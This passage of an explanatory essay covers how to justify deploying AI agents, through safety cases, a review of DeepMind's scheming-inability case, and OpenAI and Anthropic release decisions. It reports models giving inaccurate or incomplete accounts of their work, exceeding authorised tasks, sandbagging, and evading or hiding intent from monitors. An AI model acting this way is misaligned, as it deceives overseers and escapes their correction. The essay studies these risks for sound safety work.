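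This remedy assumes that the first failures will be tolerable and that somebody will notice them. OpenAI adds that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. The remedy also assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not it expects anyone to check its work. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe. Auditors should therefore choose refunds to review at random after the agent has paid them, so that nothing on a ticket shows it will be reviewed.

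The retailer can check for this by comparing how the agent handles closely matched tickets in tests and in live use. Wrong refunds are too rare to compare this way, but the retailer can use a more common behaviour, such as passing a ticket to an employee. If the agent passes on 5% of 1,000 test tickets and 8% of 1,000 matching live ones, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. The cause might be evaluation awareness or a fault in the test database. Either way, the retailer should stop treating the test results as a forecast until it has found the reason. Matching rates would be mildly reassuring, but an agent could pass on tickets at the same rate in both settings and still be more careful with refunds in a test.

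## How can separate pieces of evidence be combined into one justification?

By now the retailer may have a clean run of replayed tickets, a red team's report, a review of its payment software and a month of results from shadow traffic. None of these alone justifies letting the agent pay refunds. Collecting them isn't enough either, because a collection doesn't show which result supports which conclusion, or whether two results depend on the same mistake.

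Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long combined separate pieces of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are among the researchers now debating how to adapt safety cases to advanced AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take "safe enough" to mean "does not pose unacceptable risk". The people writing a case must therefore decide what risk they would accept before they can argue that the system meets that standard.

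### A short safety case for the refund agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. Whoever writes the case starts with one top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

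Suppose the retailer's top claim is that wrong refunds by version 4 of its agent will cause an expected loss of at most $25,000 over the next three months. The figures in this example are again invented. The retailer divides the claim into three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a wrong refund on at most 0.1% of tickets | 3,000 tickets, drawn at random from last quarter and replayed without a wrong refund | Next quarter's tickets will resemble last quarter's, and the agent will treat them as it treated the replayed ones |
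| No ticket can cost more than $100 in wrong refunds | Engineers read the payment software and tried to exceed its limit | Nobody will change the software |
| The agent will handle at most 250,000 tickets | The ticket system sends any further tickets to employees | Enough employees will be available |

The argument joining them is arithmetic: $250{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \$100 = \$25{,}000$. If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim must also be true, so a critic can concentrate on the sub-claims.

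The critic then looks for defeaters, reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim or the step that supports it. For example, the payment software may limit each payment to $100 without limiting the number of payments. If the agent can pay three times on one ticket, the second sub-claim is false. The retailer can remove this defeater by making the software refuse a second payment on the same ticket.

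Another defeater is that disputes may become more common, which would make last quarter's tickets a poor guide. The retailer can address this by sending disputes to employees once they make up a larger share of tickets than they did last quarter. The objection that the agent may have recognised the copied order database as a test is harder to answer. Comparing the agent's behaviour on matching test and live tickets would help, but some doubt would remain, and the retailer should acknowledge it in the case.

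### Assurance 2.0

Software dependability specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way of writing such cases in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2021). They want a case to provide "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They took the term from philosophers who hold that a person knows something only if no further truth would undermine their reasons for believing it.

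In Assurance 2.0, the steps between claims should ideally be deductive, like the retailer's arithmetic. Each step also needs a side-warrant, a stated reason why the step is valid. In writing one for the top claim, the retailer would see that its sum includes only wrong refunds. The $25,000 would not include the harm done if the agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, so the case supports a conclusion about refunds but not about the agent's safety in general.

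The step from evidence to the lowest claims can't be deductive, so the approach uses measures such as the likelihood ratio to weigh the evidence there. It also includes searching for defeaters, recording each one, and either answering it or explaining why the remaining risk is accepted.

People disagree about which doubts are credible, and the easiest way for a team to meet the standard of having no unanswered defeaters is not to look for any. The standard is therefore only as demanding as the search for defeaters, which is why Assurance 2.0 places so much weight on critics.

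### Why counting evidence misleads

The length of a list of favourable results is not a reliable measure of safety, though a manager may read it as one. Suppose the agent is either good, with a failure rate of 0.03%, or bad, with a failure rate of 0.1%. A good agent has about a 50% chance of handling 2,300 random tickets without a wrong refund, and a bad one has about a 10% chance. A clean batch of that size is therefore about five times as likely to come from a good agent as from a bad one.

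With two clean batches, $E_1$ and $E_2$, the odds of a good agent ($G$) against a bad one ($B$) are

$$\frac{\Pr(G \mid E_1, E_2)}{\Pr(B \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{\Pr(G)}{\Pr(B)} \times \frac{\Pr(E_1 \mid G)}{\Pr(E_1 \mid B)} \times \frac{\Pr(E_2 \mid G, E_1)}{\Pr(E_2 \mid B, E_1)}.$$

If the manager starts with even odds, the first batch raises them to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. A second, independent batch raises them to 25 to 1, or 96%. But if the second batch repeats the same tickets and the agent gives the same answers, a clean result is certain whichever agent it is. The likelihood ratio for the second batch is then 1, so the probability stays at 83%.

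More often, two results overlap without being identical, because they depend on a common assumption. Suppose a program checks the refunds, and there is a 10% chance that it is broken and approves everything. The probability that the agent is good is then 74% after one clean batch, 75% after two, 68% after three, and back to about 50% after ten. Even a good agent would rarely complete ten perfect batches, so such a record is mostly evidence that the checking program is broken. Adding a few wrong refunds to see whether the program catches them would be far more useful than an eleventh batch.

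Researchers have studied this problem as "multi-legged arguments", in which two or more lines of reasoning support the same claim. Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) modelled a safety claim supported by both testing and a mathematical check of the software. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut doubt about the claim by two-thirds. They also found that an entirely supportive second leg could sometimes lower confidence overall, as the third clean batch did here. Their model was idealised, and they took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

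People can also make the same mistakes without copying from each other. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or small teams separately write a program from the same specification, then ran each program on a million inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of these inputs, far more than would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The programmers had evidently found the same inputs difficult. The retailer should not assume that two reviewers, or two language models used as graders, will miss different wrong refunds. If both have read the same ambiguous policy on gift cards, they may approve the same mistakes.

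### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind applied the safety-case approach to scheming, a much more serious risk, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. A scheming model covertly pursues objectives that conflict with its developer's intentions.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer could make: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. DeepMind chose the first and argued roughly as follows.

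1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can use.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then DeepMind's leading model, lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So the model could not cause severe harm in internal use, even if it were misaligned.

This avoids having to establish a model's goals, which is difficult. For the first premise, DeepMind reasoned partly by analogy with its employees. Ordinary supervision had been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill to sabotage it. For the second premise, the researchers ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to do something forbidden and hide the evidence. In most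 of the awareness tests, the model had to infer that finishing a task required changing a configuration file.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) critically examines this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. One of them co-invented Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so their criticism that the case doesn't follow that method's conventions partly reflects a reviewer's own preferences. Readers can judge the criticisms of the evidence separately.

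Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. They then checked the logic, drew a model of the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, weighed the test results and looked for counterexamples. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a case tend to notice evidence in its favour.

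DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products used by billions of people.

The eleven awareness tests provided much less evidence than eleven distinct tests would have. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them probed essentially the same ability, the one involving the configuration file, so they counted about three distinct tests. As an illustration, if each distinct test favoured inability by 1.5 to 1, eleven would raise a 50% probability of inability to about 99%, but three would raise it only to 77%. The reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally but published no numbers, because the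 estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, including the one about covering tracks. Two others were weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of cases, although this may show persuasiveness more than stealth.

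Sandbagging would make a model seem to lack both abilities, so the two sets of tests are not independent evidence. The reviewers add that the case comes close to assuming what it should prove, since a model with some awareness could have a reason to hide it. One plausible reply is that a model too unaware to notice a configuration file is unlikely to recognise a test and fool its designers, but this needs support from outside those tests, such as evidence from the model's internals.

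The reviewers turned their main objections into three counter-cases, arguments that the original conclusion does not follow. In the first, they argued that the tests could not show that the abilities were absent. Besides the problems of overlap and underperformance, the tests mainly covered the language model, one of eleven components into which the reviewers divided the deployed system. A prompt, a stored memory or a tool could supply information that the model had failed to find in a test.

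In the second counter-case, the reviewers challenged the comparison with employees. AI agents can work faster than people can check, many copies may make the same mistake, and the people checking them become tired or too trusting. Ordinary supervision of people also fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

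Neither accident required any stealth, so both are good evidence against the premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. However, Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and a scheming model, unlike the people in these accidents, would have to get a harmful change past review on purpose. The examples suggest that such a model might need much less stealth than the most skilled humans have, but they don't show that it would need none.

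The third counter-case concerned what the tests don't cover. Test scores don't show whether DeepMind would control later changes to the model, protect its testing software from interference or keep up its supervision under commercial pressure. Other safety-critical industries require evidence about such processes as well as about the product.

Barrett and colleagues accepted that the results give moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the tested behaviours, but found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release the tests publicly, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. The counter-cases did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

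DeepMind had a limited part in the review. Mary Phuong clarified the intended top claim before it began, and the company could comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it expected supervision to prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. By the reviewers' labels, DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters they listed, including underperformance and the small number of people in the human comparison. However, it had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

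It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the case in deciding to deploy the model, but the reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If the case was a research exercise, the missing definitions matter less, but the nine tests still all measure one ability, so they don't count as nine independent pieces of evidence.

The review is weaker evidence that its own method works. The reviewers had already raised many of the concerns in their first readings, before the structured analysis, although they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. Nobody compared their findings with what six equally experienced critics would have found without the method.

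### Fixed machinery and trained models

A safety case for a railway signal can rely on a detailed specification. Engineers know what each component should do, can work through how it might fail, and can expect the case to remain largely valid until someone changes the design. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases also deal with chance, human operators and gradual changes in use, but describe several further difficulties with AI.

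Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list every hazard from the design. OpenAI, for instance, learned of some failures in its long-running model only when its staff began using it. The retailer's list of ways to lose money will be incomplete for the same reason.

There may also be no agreed right answer to measure the system against. Developers then often argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces, but perhaps nobody has ever properly assessed those. The retailer's refund policy provides a right answer for only some refunds. If it doesn't mention gift cards, two auditors may disagree about whether a gift card refund was wrong, and the 0.1% in the first sub-claim has no definite meaning for those tickets.

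Many companies build their systems on a model that a vendor can change without telling them. The retailer's evidence concerns version 4 of its agent. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the retailer may still call the agent version 4, but the 3,000 clean tickets came from a different system. The case should therefore identify the exact model, and the retailer should ask the vendor to keep it available.

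These difficulties make a safety case for AI less certain, but they also give its authors more reason to write down their assumptions. Without a written case, the retailer might not notice that changing the model had removed the evidence for its first sub-claim.

### When a case becomes paperwork

A well-organised argument can persuade readers even when the thinking behind it is poor. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. In his official review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they left over 40% of the hazards unresolved. A careful safety case would have had a good chance of revealing the danger.

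Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case does not by itself ensure that the people responsible understand the risks. They recommend that developers state which decision the case supports, what would overturn it and which parts are weakest. The developer should name the company as the author, because the company is responsible for the release and employees may find it hard to accept criticism of a document that carries their names. Reviewers should form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's. If evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and let trusted outsiders examine it.

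A single round of criticism in the DeepMind review took about four months of one person's work, and a company under pressure to release a product may not want to wait for a second.

OpenAI proposes some similar remedies for its own training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI says structured safety documents should be required before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

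Under the guidelines, someone outside the training team writes a "dissent report", in which they look for weaknesses in the case and estimate the risk separately. The training team must respond. Bu adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, that senior leaders then review the case and can each veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and the company must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it. To address some of the doubts about tests, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

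By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described several layers of protection, intended to reduce dependence on any one safeguard, and said the Hugging Face attack had shown why isolating models from the internet is not enough. The benefit of several layers, like that of two legs of an argument, depends on whether they fail together. If a model keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning, both the alignment tests and the monitors that read this reasoning may miss them.

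Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement on current practice if fully implemented. The dissent report and the vetoes are good ways to counter the tendency to see only favourable evidence. However, the dissenter and the senior leaders work for the company whose product a veto would delay. Outside reviewers are freer to object but usually know less about the system, as the DeepMind review showed, so a developer needs both internal and outside reviewers.

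The retailer could apply the idea by having an employee with no stake in the project spend a few days trying to show how the agent might lose more than $25,000, before a manager reads the case for the agent. That employee might well ask whether the agent can pay the same ticket twice.

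## How much evidence is enough to deploy?

A safety case may show with 95% confidence that wrong refunds will cost the retailer at most $25,000 over three months. The manager still has to decide whether that loss is acceptable and whether 95% confidence is enough. Statistics alone can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim, or rejecting a true one, when the evidence falls short of proof. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because of this risk, scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without judging which mistakes are worse. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends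 on what would happen if the hypothesis were false. Rudner would demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a laboratory can't set one standard of proof that suits both. On this view, the retailer's testers should report a bound on the failure rate and let the manager decide what to do. A tester's wish to see the agent released would then be less likely to affect the results.

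Rudner had already argued that anyone who announces a probability is accepting a claim about that probability, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. This is not very convincing, because a person can be 90% confident of something without first accepting a separate claim about that probability. Heather Douglas gave a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that researchers make uncertain judgements long before they calculate a probability. In her main example, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the poison dioxin and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Pathologists may exaggerate the danger if they count the doubtful slides as cancer, or miss it if they count them as healthy.

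The retailer's testers face the same choice when it's unclear from the policy whether a gift card refund was wrong. They could report the results under both interpretations, but they can't do this for every small judgement.

Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) allows values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as evidence. The $1.5 million that the agent might save is a reason to accept some risk, but it isn't evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes. Much of Jeffrey's advice is still useful within these limits. If the testers state their scoring rule and give bounds at several confidence levels, the manager can see which judgements affect the decision.

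### One test result, two decisions

Suppose the agent would save the retailer $1.5 million a year in wages. It has handled 3,000 randomly chosen tickets without a failure, so by the rule of three it should cause at most 1,000 failures in a year of one million tickets.

If the failure is a wrong refund, and each one costs $400 including staff time and lost customers, the loss is at most $400,000, and the retailer comes out at least $1.1 million ahead. If the failure is instead sending one customer's address to another, who may use it to threaten the first, and the harm averages $50,000, the same 1,000 failures would cost $50 million. Equally strong evidence is therefore enough to deploy in the refund case but not in the address case.

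Let $S$ be the yearly saving, $N$ the number of tickets and $c$ the cost of a failure. The agent breaks even at a failure rate of

$$p^* = \frac{S}{Nc}, \qquad \text{which takes about} \quad n = \frac{3}{p^*} = \frac{3Nc}{S} \quad \text{clean tests.}$$

The number of tests therefore rises in proportion to the cost of a failure.

| Cost of one failure | Failures a year at break-even | Failure rate | Clean tests needed |
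|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 3,750 | 375 in 100,000 | 800 |
| $5,000 | 300 | 30 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| $50,000 | 30 | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |

The 95% confidence level in this calculation is also a choice. For failures that cost $50,000, a manager who wants 99% confidence needs about 154,000 clean tests, and one who accepts 90% needs about 77,000. A manager who compares average losses instead of worst cases, and who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, needs only about 33,000. All of these calculations are correct, and the managers differ in how much they would give up to avoid a bad outcome.

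### When another test is worth its cost

More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. If the retailer trusts its bound, more tests for wrong refunds can't change the decision, because the agent is profitable even in the worst case.

For address leaks, suppose for simplicity that the agent is either careful, leaking one a year, or careless, leaking 100. A careful agent brings a net gain of $1.45 million a year and a careless one a net loss of $3.5 million. If the manager is 80% confident that the agent is careful, releasing it now is worth $0.8 \times 1.45 - 0.2 \times 3.5 = 0.46$ million dollars a year on average.

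Suppose the manager first runs 30,000 more tickets and releases the agent only if it leaks nothing. A careful agent has a 97% chance of passing, and a careless one about 5%. Before the cost of the test, this plan is worth about $1.09 million on average, or $630,000 more than immediate release. At $5 a ticket the test costs $150,000, so it is a good investment unless it causes a very long delay, since each month of delay gives up $125,000 in saved wages.

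After a clean result, the chance that the agent is careless falls to about 1.3%. Even a perfect test would then be worth only about $44,000, so the manager should not pay for another 30,000 tickets. These figures depend on the invented 80% and on the test being able to reveal a careless agent. If the agent leaks addresses only when it does not recognise a test, the extra tickets are worth much less.

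### Shadow running, staged release and reversibility

The retailer can also gather evidence by running the agent on shadow traffic while employees keep sending the real replies. At one million tickets a year, collecting 100,000 would take about five weeks. The retailer would give up about $150,000 in savings and have to pay for the checking, but the agent could not send anyone's address to a stranger.

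Staged release also shows how customers respond to the agent. The retailer first lets the agent handle a small share of tickets and increases that share as evidence comes in. Suppose the manager will risk an average loss of $100,000 in each stage, assuming the worst failure rate consistent with the evidence. After 3,000 clean tests that rate is 0.1%, so the first stage can include 2,000 tickets, with two leaks expected at worst. If no leaks occur, the total rises to 5,000 clean tickets and the next stage can include about 3,300. Seven clean stages bring the total past 100,000.

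This works only if someone discovers a leak before the next stage begins. The retailer should also choose the tickets for each stage at random. If it starts with the easiest ones, a first stage without leaks will be weak evidence that later stages won't have any.

The size of a stage can depend on how quickly the retailer can stop. An agent that leaks 100 addresses a year leaks about two in its first week, so switching it off then would limit the loss to about $100,000 instead of $5 million. But switching it off doesn't undo the harm it has already done. The retailer can ask customers to return refunds, but it can't undo the leak of an address. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't even withdraw the model, because other people will have copies.

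### The alternative, and who bears the harm

The calculation so far leaves out mistakes by employees, who also send letters to the wrong address. If they leak 20 addresses a year, the agent can leak 50 before the retailer and its customers are worse off overall, and 60,000 clean tests are enough. To use this argument, the retailer has to measure its employees' failure rate as carefully as the agent's. It should also consider that one careless employee affects only some of the tickets, while a fraudster who finds a phrase that makes the agent reveal addresses can use it repeatedly.

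The calculation also offsets customers' losses against the retailer's savings, even though they fall on different people. Suppose the retailer expects to pay $1,000 for each leak and the customer bears the other $49,000. A manager who counts only the company's costs will find that 2,000 clean tests are enough, and will already have more than that. Even when all the costs are included, a positive total does not show that the harmed customers agreed to the risk or will be compensated. Delaying deployment may also hurt customers, for example if they wait three days for an employee when the agent would answer in a minute. The retailer should count that loss too, but the customers who would benefit from faster answers are not the same group as those harmed by leaks.

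### Authorising a use

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose conditions for deployment that large savings can't outweigh. They accept that evidence about a model's internals is useful, but consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive test for deployment. In their view, a system nobody can explain may be acceptable if people can check its outputs. Even a full explanation may not justify deployment if nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes.

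Supporters of basing deployment decisions on system-specific evidence give two main reasons. The first is that models perform unevenly on similar tasks, so an authority should approve a particular use, not a model in general. The same model might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for diagnosing patients without a doctor. The second is that societies have long relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without needing a theory of her cognition, because it can rely on her training, examinations and supervised practice, and on institutions that monitor her results, hear complaints and can withdraw her licence.

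The paper also cites Basu and colleagues' work on missed hazards as evidence that understanding a model may not be enough to control it.

Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, with six components.

| Component | What should be in place | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use falls within the authorised use | Tickets about other matters go to employees |
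| Verifier strength | Someone or something can check the outputs | Auditors compare refunds with the policy |
| Monitoring maturity | A sound plan for detecting failures after release | Auditors review a random sample each week |
| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | One manager answers for the agent |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | A refused customer can ask an employee to decide |
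| Revocation readiness | Stated triggers and procedures for withdrawal | The manager switches the agent off after two leaks |

Each component $v_i$ scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min} = \min(v_1, \dots, v_6),$$

so a single zero blocks the deployment. An average would let a developer make up for having no appeals process by running more tests. The rule would have serious effects in medicine. In a review that the paper cites, only 62 of 692 approved AI medical devices (9.0%) had a prospective study for monitoring them after release.

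The list helps the retailer by revealing a harm missing from the safety case, which counted wrong refunds but not customers the agent wrongly refuses. But it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough, because a retailer with 3,000 clean tickets could have the same six scores as one with 100,000. Konrad and colleagues describe the components as necessary conditions, and say that meeting them only permits an institution to consider deployment. The institution still has to weigh the remaining risk.

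### What people know about surgeons

The comparison with surgeons offers limited reassurance about AI systems, because examiners already know a great deal about people in general. A surgeon who has done an operation well a hundred times will probably do it well tomorrow. Her skill tends to carry over to similar operations, and tiredness, alcohol and age impair it in familiar ways. She can often tell when a case is beyond her, and she has reasons to avoid killing a patient. Medical schools have also watched generations of students go from examinations into practice. No one has a complete theory of surgeons, but these narrower facts justify trusting one after a limited number of tests.

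Few such facts are known about models. Performance on one task may not carry over to a similar one, and a model can be fluent and confident when it is wrong. The threat of a lawsuit may make the retailer more careful, but it doesn't affect the agent as it would a surgeon. A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, while copies of a model can make the same mistake in thousands of places.

In some ways, though, models are easier to test than people. The retailer can give its agent the same ticket a thousand times and record every step, which no hospital could do with a surgeon.

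Konrad and colleagues say that their analogy concerns institutions and doesn't treat AI as a human expert, which is a fair answer to the charge that they confuse the two. The analogy supports monitoring, appeals and withdrawal for AI systems. But licensing boards can rely on a few examinations partly because of what they already know about people, so the retailer may need far more test evidence than a board does.

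### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

The companies that build the most capable models make similar decisions, but the possible harms are much larger. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after judging how dangerous the model was and whether its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

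OpenAI paused some of the work in August, before it had all this evidence, when it knew only that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

Astra's safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" before OpenAI could release it. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

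Although OpenAI still had doubts about the safeguards, it released the model with extra monitoring and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It did not publish a numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI released Astra in short stages. The company first used it internally under restrictions. At launch, OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to add ChatGPT's paying subscribers "over the coming days". A few days can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare or slow-developing ones.

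OpenAI's own test of whether Astra would exceed its authorised target found no such cases, but an outside test was less favourable. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran before the release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The two tests used different tasks, but the contrast shows how much a score-based release rule can depend on the choice of test.

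### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI had doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra, and this time it cancelled the planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

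Jain also described a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful but more likely to exceed its permissions. The retailer faces the same trade-off, because an agent that passes every difficult ticket to an employee will rarely pay a wrong refund but will save little money.

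Shelving GPT-6.1 was easier for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company could keep improving the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 had failed partly on honest reporting. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but OpenAI has not published a threshold, so readers can't tell how much reporting failure it will accept.

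### Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 after comparing it with several thresholds. A model reaches one of these, CB-2, if it can in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 fell short because its results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. But Anthropic had held the judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so its judgement about Opus 5.5 was also uncertain. It placed Opus 5.5 in the lower category despite this uncertainty, but kept the expanded biological safeguards it had used for other recent models.

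For AI research, Anthropic considered whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Its internal measures did not show this, and it described outside testing as consistent with its conclusion. One outside tester, the research organisation METR (2026), had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work gives only limited support to the company's judgement.

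Anthropic was more cautious about cyber misuse. Without the safeguards used in the product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests. The company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around its safeguards, even though this would block some harmless requests. It also kept its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at low, having raised it from very low three weeks earlier after incidents in its cyber evaluations. It went ahead with both releases despite the higher rating.

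Anthropic also sets the thresholds and can change them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons among the changes since the previous report. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy behind them is a plan with few binding commitments that depends on trust in the company. A company that revises a threshold after seeing a model's results can make almost any evidence sufficient, though developers may have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more. The retailer can guard against this by writing down, before testing begins, what an address leak costs, how many leaks it will accept and who may change those figures.

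## How long does the evidence hold after release?

Once the retailer releases its agent, the evidence behind the decision starts to go out of date. The vendor may replace the underlying model, or an employee may reword the instructions or connect a new tool. Customers may learn which complaints lead to a refund and tell others. Even if the agent and its customers stay the same, the share of disputes may rise.

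Developers have no theory that lets them predict, from the size of a change to a trained model, how much its behaviour will change. By contrast, an engineer who makes a bracket slightly thinner can calculate roughly how much weaker it will be.

The retailer could repeat every test after every change. But at $5 a ticket, each 3,000-ticket test costs $15,000. If the retailer edits the instructions every week, it will spend $780,000 a year, just over half of what it hopes to save in wages. To retest less, it needs to know which evidence each change invalidates.

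### Evidence with an expiry date

In *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), Srivastava (2026) proposes keeping a record for each piece of evidence. The record identifies the exact configuration tested, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. It also gives the date, the owner, a review date and, where needed, an expiry date.

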